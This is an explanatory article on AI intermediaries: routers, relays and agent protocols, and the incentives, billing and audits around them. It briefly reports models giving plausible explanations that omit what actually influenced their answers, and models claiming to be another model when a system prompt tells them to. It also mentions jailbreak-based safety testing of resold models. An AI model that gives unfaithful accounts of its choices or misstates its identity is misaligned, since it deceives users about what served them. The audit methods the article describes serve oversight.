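# AI agents as intermediaries to other AI services: trust, disclosure and audit

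## What an AI intermediary is and why it is hard to check

An AI intermediary is software that selects, calls or resells other AI services on a user's behalf. These services can be models, tools or AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over several steps and act through other software. Examples of intermediaries include a chat assistant that hands a calculation to an outside tool, a router that decides which model or provider answers a request, and a marketplace that matches requests to agents. The company that runs an intermediary is its operator.

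Internet intermediaries existed long before AI agents. Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents and the Progressive Intermediation Between Users and Online Services*, trace them from the domain name system (the directory that turns web addresses into machine addresses) through search engines, social media and super apps to AI agents. They argue that AI agents form a structurally distinct layer because they generate answers probabilistically and can carry out actions the user has delegated. A search engine returns a list, whose order may be biased, and the user chooses from it. An assistant that does the whole task also makes the choice, and the user may never see the options it rejected. Rondina and colleagues caution that most of the evidence concerns chatbots and answer engines, since agents that book, buy or submit things for people are still at an early stage of deployment.

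### One request, from end to end

Suppose a user gives an AI assistant a document and types "translate this contract with the best service under $5". The assistant passes the job to a router, run by a separate company, which picks one of several translation services. The chosen service is available through a tool server, a program offering functions that AI agents can call. The tool server sends the text to a translation model at yet another company, and the translation comes back along the same path. The companies and prices in this example are invented.

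The operator charges the user $4.50. Out of that it pays the router company 10 cents and the owner of the tool server $3.50. The server owner pays the model's provider 40 cents and sends $1 back to the operator as a referral fee.

| Party | What reaches it | What it may never learn | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The translation and a charge of $4.50 | Which services the router compared, which model did the work, the referral fee | The translation |
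| Operator of the assistant | The whole conversation, the contract, the price limit | Which model the server owner really uses | $1.90 |
| Router company | The job, the candidate services and their prices | The rest of the conversation, the referral fee | $0.10 |
| Server owner | The contract and the target language | Who the user is, the $5 limit | $2.10 |
| Model provider | The text to translate | Who the user is, what the user paid | $0.40 |

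The user can check the price on the bill. "Best" is harder to check, because someone who needs a translation often cannot read the language it is in, and so cannot judge it even after receiving it. Economists use the term "credence goods" for things whose quality the buyer cannot assess even after purchase. Legal advice and car repairs are the usual examples.

Even the price limit is hard to guarantee, because an AI agent spends money as it works, on tokens (the units of text by which model providers bill), computing time and tool fees. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites work by Bai and colleagues in which token use on the same coding task varied up to thirtyfold between runs of the same model. Frontier models also underestimated their own token use when asked to predict it. Token use probably varies less when translating a fixed text than when writing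 code, but an assistant that promises "under $5" before starting may still be guessing, unless another component enforces the limit.

### The principal-agent problem, and two meanings of "agent"

In economics, a principal is a person or firm on whose behalf another party, the agent, acts. The principal-agent problem arises when the two have different interests and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does or knows. American law also defines agency as a relationship between two parties. According to Cheong and colleagues, it begins when a principal indicates that someone shall act on the principal's behalf, that person consents, and the principal keeps a right of control.

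In computing, an agent is a program. A standard textbook definition, which Rondina and colleagues quote from Russell and Norvig, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A thermostat meets this definition but has no duty of loyalty to anyone. Cheong and colleagues write "Agent" with a capital letter for the legal role and hold that AI agents do not fill it in most current settings. In the translation request, the agent in the economist's sense is the operator, a company that can profit from the choice and can be taken to court. The AI agent is the program through which the operator acts. Users can easily mistake the fact that software acts for them for a legal duty it owes them.

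Hidden action is something the acting party does that the principal cannot observe. For example, a user may ask for the best service, and the router may send the contract to whichever service its settings list first, without comparing any. The user gets a fluent document whether or not the router compared services. Economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. Care costs money, and because nobody can see whether the acting party took any, it has a constant incentive to skimp.

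Hidden information is something a party knows about its own quality that others cannot see before choosing it. Suppose the server owner has learned from complaints that its service garbles indemnity clauses. The router lists it next to a more careful and more expensive rival, but the listing does not show which is more careful. This leads to adverse selection, in which buyers who cannot recognise careful work will not pay extra for it, careful services lose customers or cut corners, and average quality falls.

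A conflict of interest is a payment, cost saving or ownership tie that gives the operator a reason to choose against the user's interest. Suppose a second translation service does better work, but charges the operator $3.00 and pays no referral fee. The operator would keep $1.40 of the user's money with that service, compared with $1.90 with the first, so it would earn 50 cents more per request by choosing the worse one. An operator could have a similar reason without a referral fee if it owned the tool server, or if it sold flat subscriptions and saved money whenever it used a cheaper model.

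These problems need different solutions. A reliable record of conduct helps against hidden action, and testing services before anyone chooses them helps against hidden information. A conflict of interest can survive both, since an operator may keep taking the fee openly. A bad choice also doesn't prove a bad motive. Cheong and colleagues point out that, without internal logs or the developer's prompts, outsiders can hardly tell whether a harmful output reflects insufficient testing, knowing disregard of a risk or a calculated trade-off. Similarly, a user with a poor translation has the same evidence whether the cause was the $1 or an honest mistake.

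### The two protocols that carry the requests

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, first released by Anthropic, that AI agents use to call external tools and read their results. The application the user interacts with, called the host, creates a separate client to communicate with each tool server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states as a design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history, handles the user's permissions and controls what passes between servers. The sample call in the project's release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026), contains a tool name, a search term, the protocol version and the name and version of the calling application. It has no field for a price or for the reason that tool was chosen. The same announcement puts downloads of the main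 developer kits at close to half a billion a month. This figure counts installations by developers and their build systems, so it is only an indirect measure of how many people the protocol serves.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets AI agents run by different parties find each other and exchange tasks. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). Since August 2026 it has been in the Agentic AI Foundation, alongside MCP. An agent advertises its skills and address in a file called the Agent Card. Another agent reads the card, sends a task, follows its status (working, waiting for input, completed, failed) and collects the result. The agent that sends the task does not get access to the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This is deliberate, as an early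 version of the specification (A2A Protocol) lists among its goals that agents should cooperate "without needing access to each other's internal state, memory, or tools".

A2A and MCP can be used together. A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP* gives the example of a car repair shop. A customer's assistant uses A2A to describe a rattling noise to the shop manager's agent. A mechanic agent then reads fault codes from a scanner through MCP and uses A2A to ask a supplier's agent about a part. The contract example would work similarly if a translation agency's agent replaced the tool server. That agent may call its own tools or hire another agent, while the assistant learns only that the task is "working" and later that it is "completed". In Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, engineers at the data company Eon report that A2A carries too little provenance for a second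 person to check an answer, though they would choose it again.

It is unclear how often requests travel this way. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) claims that more than 150 organisations back the protocol, while Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, counts only 5 of 22 AI firms as users. Both figures may be right, since backing a standard takes much less work than using it.

MCP's rule about conversations protects the user from the server owner, since the translation service need not receive the user's earlier remarks about how badly they want the deal. But the rule also leaves the full record only with the host, which belongs to the operator, the party collecting the referral fee. The July 2026 version of MCP lets a server answer a call by asking for more input, and a product head at the database company Supabase gives confirming the cost of a new project as a use for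 it. A translation server could ask for approval of its $3.50 in the same way. The question would still travel through the host, so the user would depend on the operator to show it. Server owners can get a wider view than any user has. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes a dashboard on which developers of published connectors (tool servers in Anthropic's directory) track adoption, errors, delays and usage by product.

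### Several masters

Under American agency law, an agent owes the principal undivided loyalty, may not take undisclosed commissions, and may serve several principals only if all of them give informed consent. A human broker who secretly kept the $1 would clearly breach these duties.

More parties shape an AI agent's behaviour than a broker's. The model developer shapes it through training. The operator writes the system prompt, standing instructions that the user does not see and that could include an instruction to prefer partner services. The server owner writes the tool description, which the model reads when choosing, and the text that the tool returns. The user contributes one sentence. Cheong and colleagues add the company that hosts the model, and conclude that none of these parties alone fits the legal role of agent and that the user has no contract with most of them. The model also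 processes all the text it receives in the same way and cannot reliably verify whose instruction it is following. A server owner can therefore end up steering the choice without anyone having agreed to it.

Cheong and colleagues grant that human agency is also untidy, with firms, employees and sub-agents all involved, but answer that the law still treats each link in such a chain as a pair of principal and agent. A court could perhaps do the same for an AI intermediary, taking user and operator first, then operator and router company, and so on. This looks workable for payments, since every link has an invoice, but much less so for the intermediary's choice, which comes from the training, system prompt and tool description together rather than from any single link.

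An AI agent should not have undivided loyalty to its user. An agent that dropped its developer's safety limits whenever a user asked would be dangerous, as Cheong and colleagues also argue. A developer's rule against forging contracts and an operator's rule favouring whoever pays a fee both divide the agent's loyalty, but only the operator's rule has to be justified to the user.

### Four ways to earn trust

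Four things could give the user grounds for trusting the intermediary: information the user can check, disclosure, audit by others, and a legal duty.

Information is worth checking only if cheating would change it. A line in the app naming the translation model fails that test, because the operator writes it and could name any model. An attestation would be better. This is a signed statement about a system that others can verify, made by a party or device that doesn't gain from it. It could establish which model ran, though hardly that the model was the best one under $5. The check also has to be cheap, since nobody would hire a second translator to verify a $4.50 job.

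Disclosure means telling the user about a conflict of interest. To be useful, it would have to come before the user chooses, state who pays and how much, and lead either users to go elsewhere or operators to drop fees they would rather not admit to. Asking the assistant why it chose a service isn't enough, because its explanation may omit the real reason. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues in which models gave plausible step-by-step explanations that left out what had influenced the answer, such as the position of the correct option in earlier examples. A disclosure about the referral fee therefore has to come from the operator's payment records.

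In an audit, someone other than the operator checks whether the operator's conduct matches its claims. A user sees one translation, but an auditor who submits a thousand contracts can see whether the intermediary chooses services that pay referral fees more often than their price and quality explain. To do this, the auditor needs either test requests that the operator cannot recognise as tests or records that the operator cannot rewrite. Cheong and colleagues report that current deployments are not built to reconstruct which party shaped which behaviour, and that the data they collect is for debugging.

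A legal duty must fall on a company that can pay, because liability cannot deter a program, which has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose. The user then has to prove a breach, which is hard when the evidence is a $1 transfer between two firms' accounts. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof onto defendants who control the evidence. An operator would then have a reason to keep good records, since it would lose the case without them. If the burden stayed with the user and no auditor had access, a duty of loyalty would probably restrain only operators already inclined to honour it.

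## Automatic model routing and token billing

A provider with several AI models can choose which one answers a request, and it counts the tokens for which it bills. Users usually see neither step, so the provider can take advantage of either without their knowledge. It gains by using a cheaper model when users pay a flat monthly subscription, and by reporting more tokens than the model produced when they pay by the token.

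### The GPT-5 model picker

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added an automatic model picker to ChatGPT. The picker sent most questions to a fast, efficient model and harder ones to a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. At the same time, OpenAI removed older models that users had been choosing for themselves.

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost at once. The columnist discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. Some users had lost a working routine, and others a personality they had grown fond of. Some also suspected that the picker was sending their requests to cheaper, less capable models. One post calling the change a bait-and-switch drew 10,000 upvotes. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring back the older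 GPT-4o, allow paying users about 3,000 reasoning requests a week, and show which model was in use for each query.

The backlash is weak evidence that the automatic model picker chose badly. Many users missed GPT-4o's warmth, which has little to do with routing, and those who suspected they were getting a cheaper model had no way to check. Platformer argues that AI companies should give users control where possible and otherwise be transparent, because users have no reason to trust a company that saves money by picking the cheapest option. Showing the model's name would also help users learn, since someone who sees the fast model handle a complicated question well may stop asking for the slow one.

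Users still have only the operator's word that the model name on the screen is correct. The name also needs to cover fallbacks, in which a service answers with another model because the usual one is overloaded or the user has reached a limit. Under a cap of 3,000 reasoning requests a week, for example, the next request gets either a different model or no answer. The menu where the user chose a model earlier can't show this, so the name has to appear on each answer. It is unclear whether the main assistants mark every fallback in 2026.

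### Mahmood's routing game

In *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, Mahmood (2026) analyses the incentives behind automatic model routing as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. A single provider offers a standard model and a reasoning model, which succeeds more often but is slower and costs more to run. The provider first decides which model receives the task and, if it starts with the standard model, how likely it is to escalate to the reasoning model after a failure (cascading). The user knows this policy and decides whether to prompt again after a failed attempt or give up.

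The user's utility is U = V·S − L, where V is the value of a finished task, S the probability that the task eventually succeeds, and L the expected total disutility from waiting. The provider's cost is J = C + P·(1 − S), where C is the expected computing cost and P a penalty for each abandoned task. The penalty represents lost future revenue, since some users who give up on a task will later cancel their subscription. The subscription fee appears in neither formula because the user pays it regardless.

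Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, a success is worth V to the user, and the delay from each attempt reduces the user's payoff by t. An attempt is then worth Vp − t to the user. If only one model is available, the user keeps trying if this value is positive and gives up after the first failure if it is negative. A user who keeps trying needs 1/p attempts on average, so the delay reduces the user's payoff by t/p in total and the provider pays c/p, where c is the computing cost of one attempt.

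The numbers in the following example are invented. The user has a flat subscription, each attempt is independent of earlier ones, and the user retries until the task succeeds.

| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's cost per attempt | 1 cent | 5 cents |
| Chance of success per attempt | 50% | 90% |
| User's cost of delay per attempt | 3 cents | 3 cents |
| Expected number of attempts | 2.0 | 1.1 |
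| Provider's expected cost until success | 2.0 cents | 5.6 cents |
| User's expected loss until success | 6.0 cents | 3.3 cents |

The provider prefers the standard model and the user prefers the reasoning model. Mahmood defines the misalignment gap as the user's utility under the best route for the user minus their utility under the route the provider picks. Here it is 2.7 cents per task. When both models are worth waiting for, the gap disappears only if the provider's ranking of the models by c/p matches the user's ranking by t/p. Unlike Mahmood's set-up, this example assumes both models are equally fast. If the reasoning model were slower, the conflict would remain as long as each attempt with it cost the user less than 5.4 cents of delay.

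Even when there is a misalignment gap, the provider's choice can have the lower total cost. In the example, the provider and user together lose 8.0 cents with the standard model, which the provider chooses, and 8.9 cents with the reasoning model. If the provider used 3 of the 3.6 cents it saves to lower the subscription price, both would be better off than with the reasoning model. But a user who can't see the routing can't tell whether the price reflects the saving.

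### When escalation and delay pay

Mahmood finds that a provider seldom minimises its cost by starting with the cheap model and escalating after a failure. In nearly all cases the best policy is static, meaning the provider sends the task to one model and leaves it there. This is because, for any fixed user behaviour, the provider's cost either only rises or only falls as escalation becomes more likely. The best escalation rate is therefore usually zero, 100%, or a threshold where the user's behaviour changes.

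The threshold matters when only the reasoning model is worth waiting for. Suppose the finished task in the example is worth 5 cents to the user. An attempt with the standard model is then worth −0.5 cents to the user, and one with the reasoning model 1.5 cents. By Mahmood's formulas, if an abandoned task costs the provider less than 3.3 cents, the provider should use the standard model and let the user leave. If it costs more, the provider should escalate to the reasoning model after 23% of failures, which is just enough to make the user stay. Starting with the reasoning model, as the user would prefer, is never the provider's best choice. "Nearly all cases" also refers to the ranges of costs and penalties that Mahmood examined, not to how many real requests fall into the exceptions.

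Mahmood also identifies when a provider gains by deliberately slowing its models. A provider that cannot raise its subscription price can use delay to give users less for the same price, because impatient users make fewer attempts. The standard model costs the provider c/p if the user stays until the task succeeds, and c + P(1 − p) if the user leaves after one failure. The second amount is smaller whenever the penalty P is less than c/p. With two models, the provider gains from slowing down as long as P is no larger than the lower c/p of the two, which is 2.0 cents in the example.

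Suppose a finished task is worth 20 cents to the user and an abandoned task costs the provider 1 cent. Without added delay, the provider uses the standard model and pays 2.0 cents per task, and the user gains 14 cents. If the provider raises the user's cost of delay to just over 10 cents per attempt, the user gives up after one failure. This saves the provider half a cent per task, reducing its cost to 1.5 cents, but the user's gain falls from 14 cents to about zero.

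Slowing down deliberately probably would not be profitable for small requests from paying customers. If a lost subscriber costs the provider $100 in future revenue, a penalty of 2 cents per abandoned task corresponds to one cancellation for every 5,000 abandoned tasks, and customers who can switch to other assistants probably cancel more often than that. The incentive grows with the cost of the task. For a long agent task that costs the provider $2 per success, slowing down would be profitable unless more than one abandoned task in 50 led to a cancellation. Users would notice the delay but could hardly tell whether it was deliberate or caused by a busy server.

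Mahmood's results are theoretical and include no data from a real service. Mahmood assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success, but a user who explains what went wrong may improve the next answer. Mahmood also assumes that users can observe the routing policy, while acknowledging that real routing strategies are hidden, which probably makes matters worse for users. In the 5-cent task, escalating after 23% of failures costs the provider 2.7 cents and never escalating costs it 2.0 cents, if the user stays either way. If users cannot see the escalation rate, the provider could promise 23% and not escalate at all until they noticed.

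### What users gain from automatic routing

Automatic routing can also serve users better than their own choice would. Suppose an easy task succeeds 95% of the time with the standard model and 99% with the reasoning model, and the delay from each attempt costs the user 3 cents and 5 cents respectively. Counting retries, the standard model costs the user an average of 3.2 cents and the provider 1.1 cents, while the reasoning model costs each of them 5.1 cents. Both are better off with the standard model, so a user who always picks the reasoning model "to be safe" wastes their own time and the provider's money. On the harder task from the table, the same delays per attempt would still make the user prefer the reasoning model, which would cost them 5.6 cents rather than 6.0.

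Mahmood cites work by Ding and colleagues in which a router predicts how difficult each task is and sends the easier ones to cheaper models. Few users could do this themselves, because they would need to know what each model is good at and how long it takes, and this changes with every release. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 came out, and most of them surely didn't want to study model names. Platformer also grants that there are good reasons to remove model menus and that some people use reasoning models when a simpler model would do. Under a flat subscription, that means higher prices or tighter limits for other subscribers.

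Provider and user therefore disagree mainly about hard tasks, where the cheap model often fails and the expensive one usually doesn't. An automatic default with a manual override would keep most of the savings and let users choose the better model when they need it. Mahmood's protections against deliberate slowness likewise include letting users select models, a service guarantee from the provider, and users who are quick to cancel.

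### "Damascus" in two tokens or four

Subscribers rarely see a token count, but developers and firms that build on someone else's model, including many intermediaries, generally pay by the token. In the contract example, the server owner might pay the model's provider 40 cents based on a count that only the provider can make.

A provider can cut the same text into tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols) in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and so charges twice as much for the same word.

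A user billed four tokens for the answer "Damascus" could run the model's published tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and get two. This would not prove the bill wrong, because a model generates its answer one token at a time and partly at random, so it can occasionally spell out "Damascus" in four pieces. Only the provider can see which tokens the model generated. A provider of a closed model could also publish a tokenizer that differs from the one it uses. A customer with thousands of answers might be able to show statistically that unusual splits occur too often, but a single bill is not enough evidence.

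Competition may increase the temptation to overreport tokens. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens and a dishonest rival offers the same model for $8. If the rival reports 25% more tokens than it used, customers pay the same per answer as they would with the honest provider, but those who compare price lists would pick the rival.

One remedy is to require providers to publish the probability of each token the model could have produced next. Many services use top-p sampling, which draws only from the most likely candidates, whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share p. The model could not have produced a split that uses a token outside this group, so the user could contest it. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, under this rule, finding the longest split that still looks possible is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable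 time.

But a dishonest provider can settle for less than the maximum overcharge. Artola Velasco and colleagues wrote a simple procedure that splits a few tokens, checks whether the result could have occurred, and reports the true count if it couldn't. They tested it on answers to 600 prompts from a public chat platform, with the models' randomness set fairly high. For a small Llama model, the procedure overcharged users by up to 11.2% at a p of 0.99, by 1.8% at 0.95 and by 0.28% at 0.90. The extra revenue more than covered the computing cost of the check. Publishing probabilities therefore limits overcharging much better when a service samples narrowly, and the overcharge that remains is almost too small to matter.

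Artola Velasco and colleagues show that providers could profit from misreporting token counts, but not that any provider does. One objection is that providers would be breaking their own terms and risking their reputation. The researchers reply that firms in other markets have done so when the incentive was strong, as with falsified car emissions data, and that many small model providers have little reputation to lose. Both points have some force. Still, a false token count is a false bill, and one leaked log could expose it. Sending a subscriber's question to a cheaper model often breaks no promise, so it is probably more common than misreporting tokens.

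### Pricing by the character

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose removing the incentive to misreport instead of trying to detect misreporting. They look for incentive-compatible prices, under which a provider never earns more by misreporting than by telling the truth. They consider only schemes in which an answer's price is the sum of its tokens' prices.

If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, a provider whose model produced the cheaper split could gain by reporting the more expensive one. An incentive-compatible pricing scheme must therefore charge the same for every split of a text. Tokenizers normally include every character as its own token, so one possible split is into single characters. The price of the text must then equal the sum of the prices of its characters, however the model split it. If all characters cost the same, the only scheme left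 is a fixed price per character. "Damascus" has eight letters and costs eight times that price, whether the provider reports two tokens or four.

A user can check a per-character bill by counting the characters. A provider can switch from per-token to per-character pricing without changing its average profit by multiplying its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. At an average of 0.25 tokens per character, for example, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters.

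A drawback of character pricing is that profit varies from answer to answer, because computing costs still depend on tokens. In simulations with the small Llama model, a provider that had earned a 20% margin under token pricing still made a profit on 92.4% of answers. Most losses came from answers with few characters per token, such as those in languages other than English. Under token pricing, speakers of these languages pay more for the same length of text. Under character pricing, the provider bears that cost and might respond by serving them less well. The theorem allows different prices for different characters, so a provider could charge more for Thai letters, but this hardly helps with languages that share an alphabet with English. A provider would also profit from tokenizers that pack more text into each token, which saves energy.

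Character pricing doesn't prevent other kinds of overcharging. A provider can still make its model wordier, as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge. It can also run a cheaper model than the one it advertises and charge the same for each character, which outsiders need separate tests to detect. Artola Velasco and colleagues also mention work by Sun and colleagues on providers that could pad the reasoning steps they bill for but don't show. Users can't count the characters in text they never see, so for reasoning models the scheme would work only if providers showed the reasoning or charged for the visible answer alone.

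### Choosing between Siri and ChatGPT

Users of Apple's voice assistant Siri, by contrast, decide when a request goes to another company's AI. Siri has been able to pass questions to ChatGPT since iOS 18.2. In early 2026 Bloomberg reported that Apple would open this arrangement to other chatbots, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, through a feature called Extensions in iOS 27. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Rumored to Feature All-New Siri App With 'Extensions' Feature* (2026) quotes the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman, who called the App Store section planned for these chatbots "a marketplace of sorts".

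Apple has not released that wider choice. It had already built Extensions but left it out of its developer conference presentation in June, according to The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri*. iClarified (2026) suggests that Apple may have feared a lawsuit from OpenAI, whose exclusive position the feature would end. iOS 27 reached the public on 14 September, and around that time a developer found private code in it that lets Claude appear as a Siri extension. Pplware's *iOS 27 esconde um segredo* reports that ordinary users cannot activate this and that ChatGPT remains the only outside option. The November preview of iOS 27.3 lets any developer connect an app's actions, such as booking a table, to Siri (ETV Bharat's *Apple Expands Siri AI App-Integration To All Developers* (2026)), but this doesn't add another chatbot to Siri's menu.

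Clubic's *Siri AI va pouvoir agir dans toutes vos applications* reports that Apple does not offer its new assistant, Siri AI, on iPhones, iPads or watches in the European Union. Pplware suggests that Apple may have prepared a choice of chatbots because of the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, but EU users do not have that choice either.

Where Siri AI is available, users can easily see when Siri hands a request to ChatGPT. *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026) describes a test version in which the user presses and holds the text field in the Siri app, taps "Ask…" and picks Siri or ChatGPT. The ChatGPT connection is off until the user enables it. Older versions of Siri could suggest ChatGPT, and users could turn off the request for confirmation. With Siri AI they can't turn it off, and according to OpenAI's help page they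 must explicitly ask for ChatGPT before Siri sends a prompt, photo or file. This is less convenient, because users now have to judge for themselves when ChatGPT would do better. For the wider version, which lets users choose other companies' models, Bloomberg reported that Apple also planned a different voice for each company's model and a notice that Apple is not responsible for what those models produce (ETV Bharat's *Apple To Let Users Choose Third-Party AI Models To Power Siri*, 2026).

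Apple has a financial interest in which chatbot a Siri user chooses. It takes a commission on subscriptions sold through the App Store, and Apple World Today (2026) reports that Gurman expects more chatbots in Siri to increase this revenue. The amount is unclear. Apple would have an incentive to favour chatbots whose users subscribe through Apple over those whose users pay on the chatbot company's website, where Apple would normally earn nothing. Apple also controls the default and would control the order of any longer menu, so it could steer users without overriding their choices.

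Choosing a service from the menu also doesn't fully determine which model replies. "ChatGPT" names a service, and OpenAI can still decide which of its models to use. "Siri" is no more specific. MacRumors' *iOS 27 Will Let You Pick Claude or Gemini Instead of ChatGPT* (2026) reported before the release that Apple planned to run its iOS 27 features on a model based on Google's Gemini. iOS 27 did bring a choice among Claude, Gemini and other models, but for app developers. According to Apple's developer page, an app can use any of these models and switch between them during a session. Someone using such an app could get one answer from Claude and the next from Gemini without seeing a menu.

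## Resellers of model access and the tests of what they deliver

A reseller of model access, or relay, sells connections to AI models that other companies run. The customer's program sends each request to the relay instead of to OpenAI or Google, and the relay forwards it under its own account and returns the answer. Customers choose relays because relays charge less, accept more forms of payment, or work in countries where the model companies don't sell. Encryption protects the connection on either side, but the relay has to decrypt a request before forwarding it, so it can read and change both requests and answers.

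A relay can also forward the request to a cheaper model and keep the difference in price. This is model substitution, which means answering with a different model from the one the user selected or paid for. A relay's customer has named a model and is paying its price, unlike a ChatGPT subscriber who leaves the choice to the automatic picker.

### Seventeen shadow APIs

Some relays, such as OpenRouter, disclose which company serves each request. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audits a more secretive kind, which it calls shadow APIs. (An API is an interface through which programs use a service.) A shadow API sells access under its own credentials, doesn't document where it forwards requests, and serves regions that the model's developer has blocked.

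The researchers searched the code behind published papers for requests that kept the official model name but went to an unofficial address. They found 17 shadow APIs used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17, and four services had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results. If a relay substituted another model, a paper that relied on it may attribute that model's results to GPT-5.

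Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three popular shadow APIs. They bought access to eight models from each service, for a total of 24 endpoints, and sent the same prompts to these endpoints and to the official APIs.

On two science and mathematics benchmarks, one shadow API scored an average of 2.6 percentage points below the official APIs, and the other two scored 6.5 and 9.8 points below. Some individual gaps were much larger. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points lower through one shadow API than through the official one. On MedQA, which uses questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through all three shadow APIs.

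To test safety, the researchers disguised harmful requests with known jailbreaks and had another model score how harmful the replies were. Under one jailbreak, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official API and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs, so a safety researcher using a shadow API would have underestimated the risk. Under a different jailbreak, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 0.02 to 0.04 at one service, which hardly matters in practice.

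### What the fingerprints show

The researchers also used LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that asks a fixed set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was a different model from the one on sale. Six of the 11 matched a weaker model. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most closely matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of these services charged the full GPT-5 price. But two endpoints matched a larger model than the one ordered: GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o, and GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. A reseller would lose money by making that switch deliberately, so cost-cutting cannot explain every mismatch.

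In a trial with endpoints that Zhang and colleagues set up, LLMmap wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so most of the 11 mismatches are probably not false alarms. But the trial included only three honest endpoints, and the GPT-5 result looks odd because the two suspicious endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official API on AIME 2025. A small model like GLM-4-9B could hardly come that close. Either the services sent only some requests to a cheaper model, or LLMmap misidentified the model.

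Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, had the correct fingerprint at all three services, yet it lost 47 points on MedQA, the largest drop in the audit. A customer who checked only the model's identity would have missed this. The researchers conjecture that the services ran the real model but cut the reasoning it does before answering, which would save money and leave the fingerprint intact. Scores also fell by almost the same amount at all three services, which may indicate a shared upstream supplier or setting.

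None of this establishes motive, because a relay may itself have been cheated by another relay it buys from, or a fallback may have gone wrong. Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" when a service sells one model and the fingerprint matches another, but they say explicitly that such a mismatch doesn't establish the operator's intent. A customer can decide whether to leave without knowing the intent, but a court would need to know it to decide on fraud.

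### Why asking a model its name proves little

The obvious check is to ask the model what it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on several open models, asking each the same kind of question 500 times. The models could often name their family and developer, because developers train them to. Fewer than 5% of their answers about size or numerical precision were correct, and many were refusals or made-up values. A seller that replaces a large Llama model with a small one can therefore pass this test without altering the model's answers, since "Llama" is correct for both.

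A seller can also dictate how a model identifies itself. When Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models in a system prompt that they were LLaMA from Meta, the models mostly said they were, though some occasionally contradicted the instruction.

A model giving the wrong name for itself is weak evidence of substitution too. Models sometimes invent facts about themselves, so a customer who pays for one model and reads the name of another may have received what they ordered. The model name that an API returns alongside the text is also just an unverified claim by the relay.

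### The audit problem

Cai and colleagues state the problem formally. The seller advertises a model M_spec and may actually use an alternative M_alt. Since answers are partly random, each model corresponds to a probability distribution. P_spec(y|x) is the probability that the advertised model answers prompt x with text y, and P_actual(y|x) is the same probability for the service the customer reaches. The auditor tests the null hypothesis

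H0: P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for all prompts x in use

against the alternative that the two differ for some prompts. A seller who wants to avoid detection can send only some of the traffic to the cheaper model. If a share p of the replies is genuine, the customer sees the mixture p·P_spec + (1 − p)·P_alt, which becomes harder to tell from P_spec as p approaches 1. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this partial replacement "dilution".

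Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that the service differs from the reference. The cause could be a different model, a hidden system prompt or an unusual setting.

**Comparing samples of text.** This test needs only the seller's replies and some trusted access to the advertised model, which supplies reference replies. In a version by Gao and colleagues called model equality testing, the auditor sends the same prompts to both and measures how similar two replies are by counting the positions where they have the same token. Suppose that, on average, two replies from the seller match in 12 positions, two reference replies also match in 12, and a seller's reply matches a reference reply in 9. The test statistic is 12 + 12 − 2·9 = 6. It would be about zero if both sets of replies came from the same distribution. To see whether 6 could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the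 replies between the two groups and recalculates the statistic. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the two distributions are the same.

Sellers can defeat this test by mixing in a close relative of the advertised model, such as a quantised version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory and computing time. When 20% of replies came from a quantised version of a large Llama model, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. The test can also flag honest sellers, because different serving software changes the text slightly. Classifiers trained to recognise each model's style tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but Cai and colleagues found that they did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantised version.

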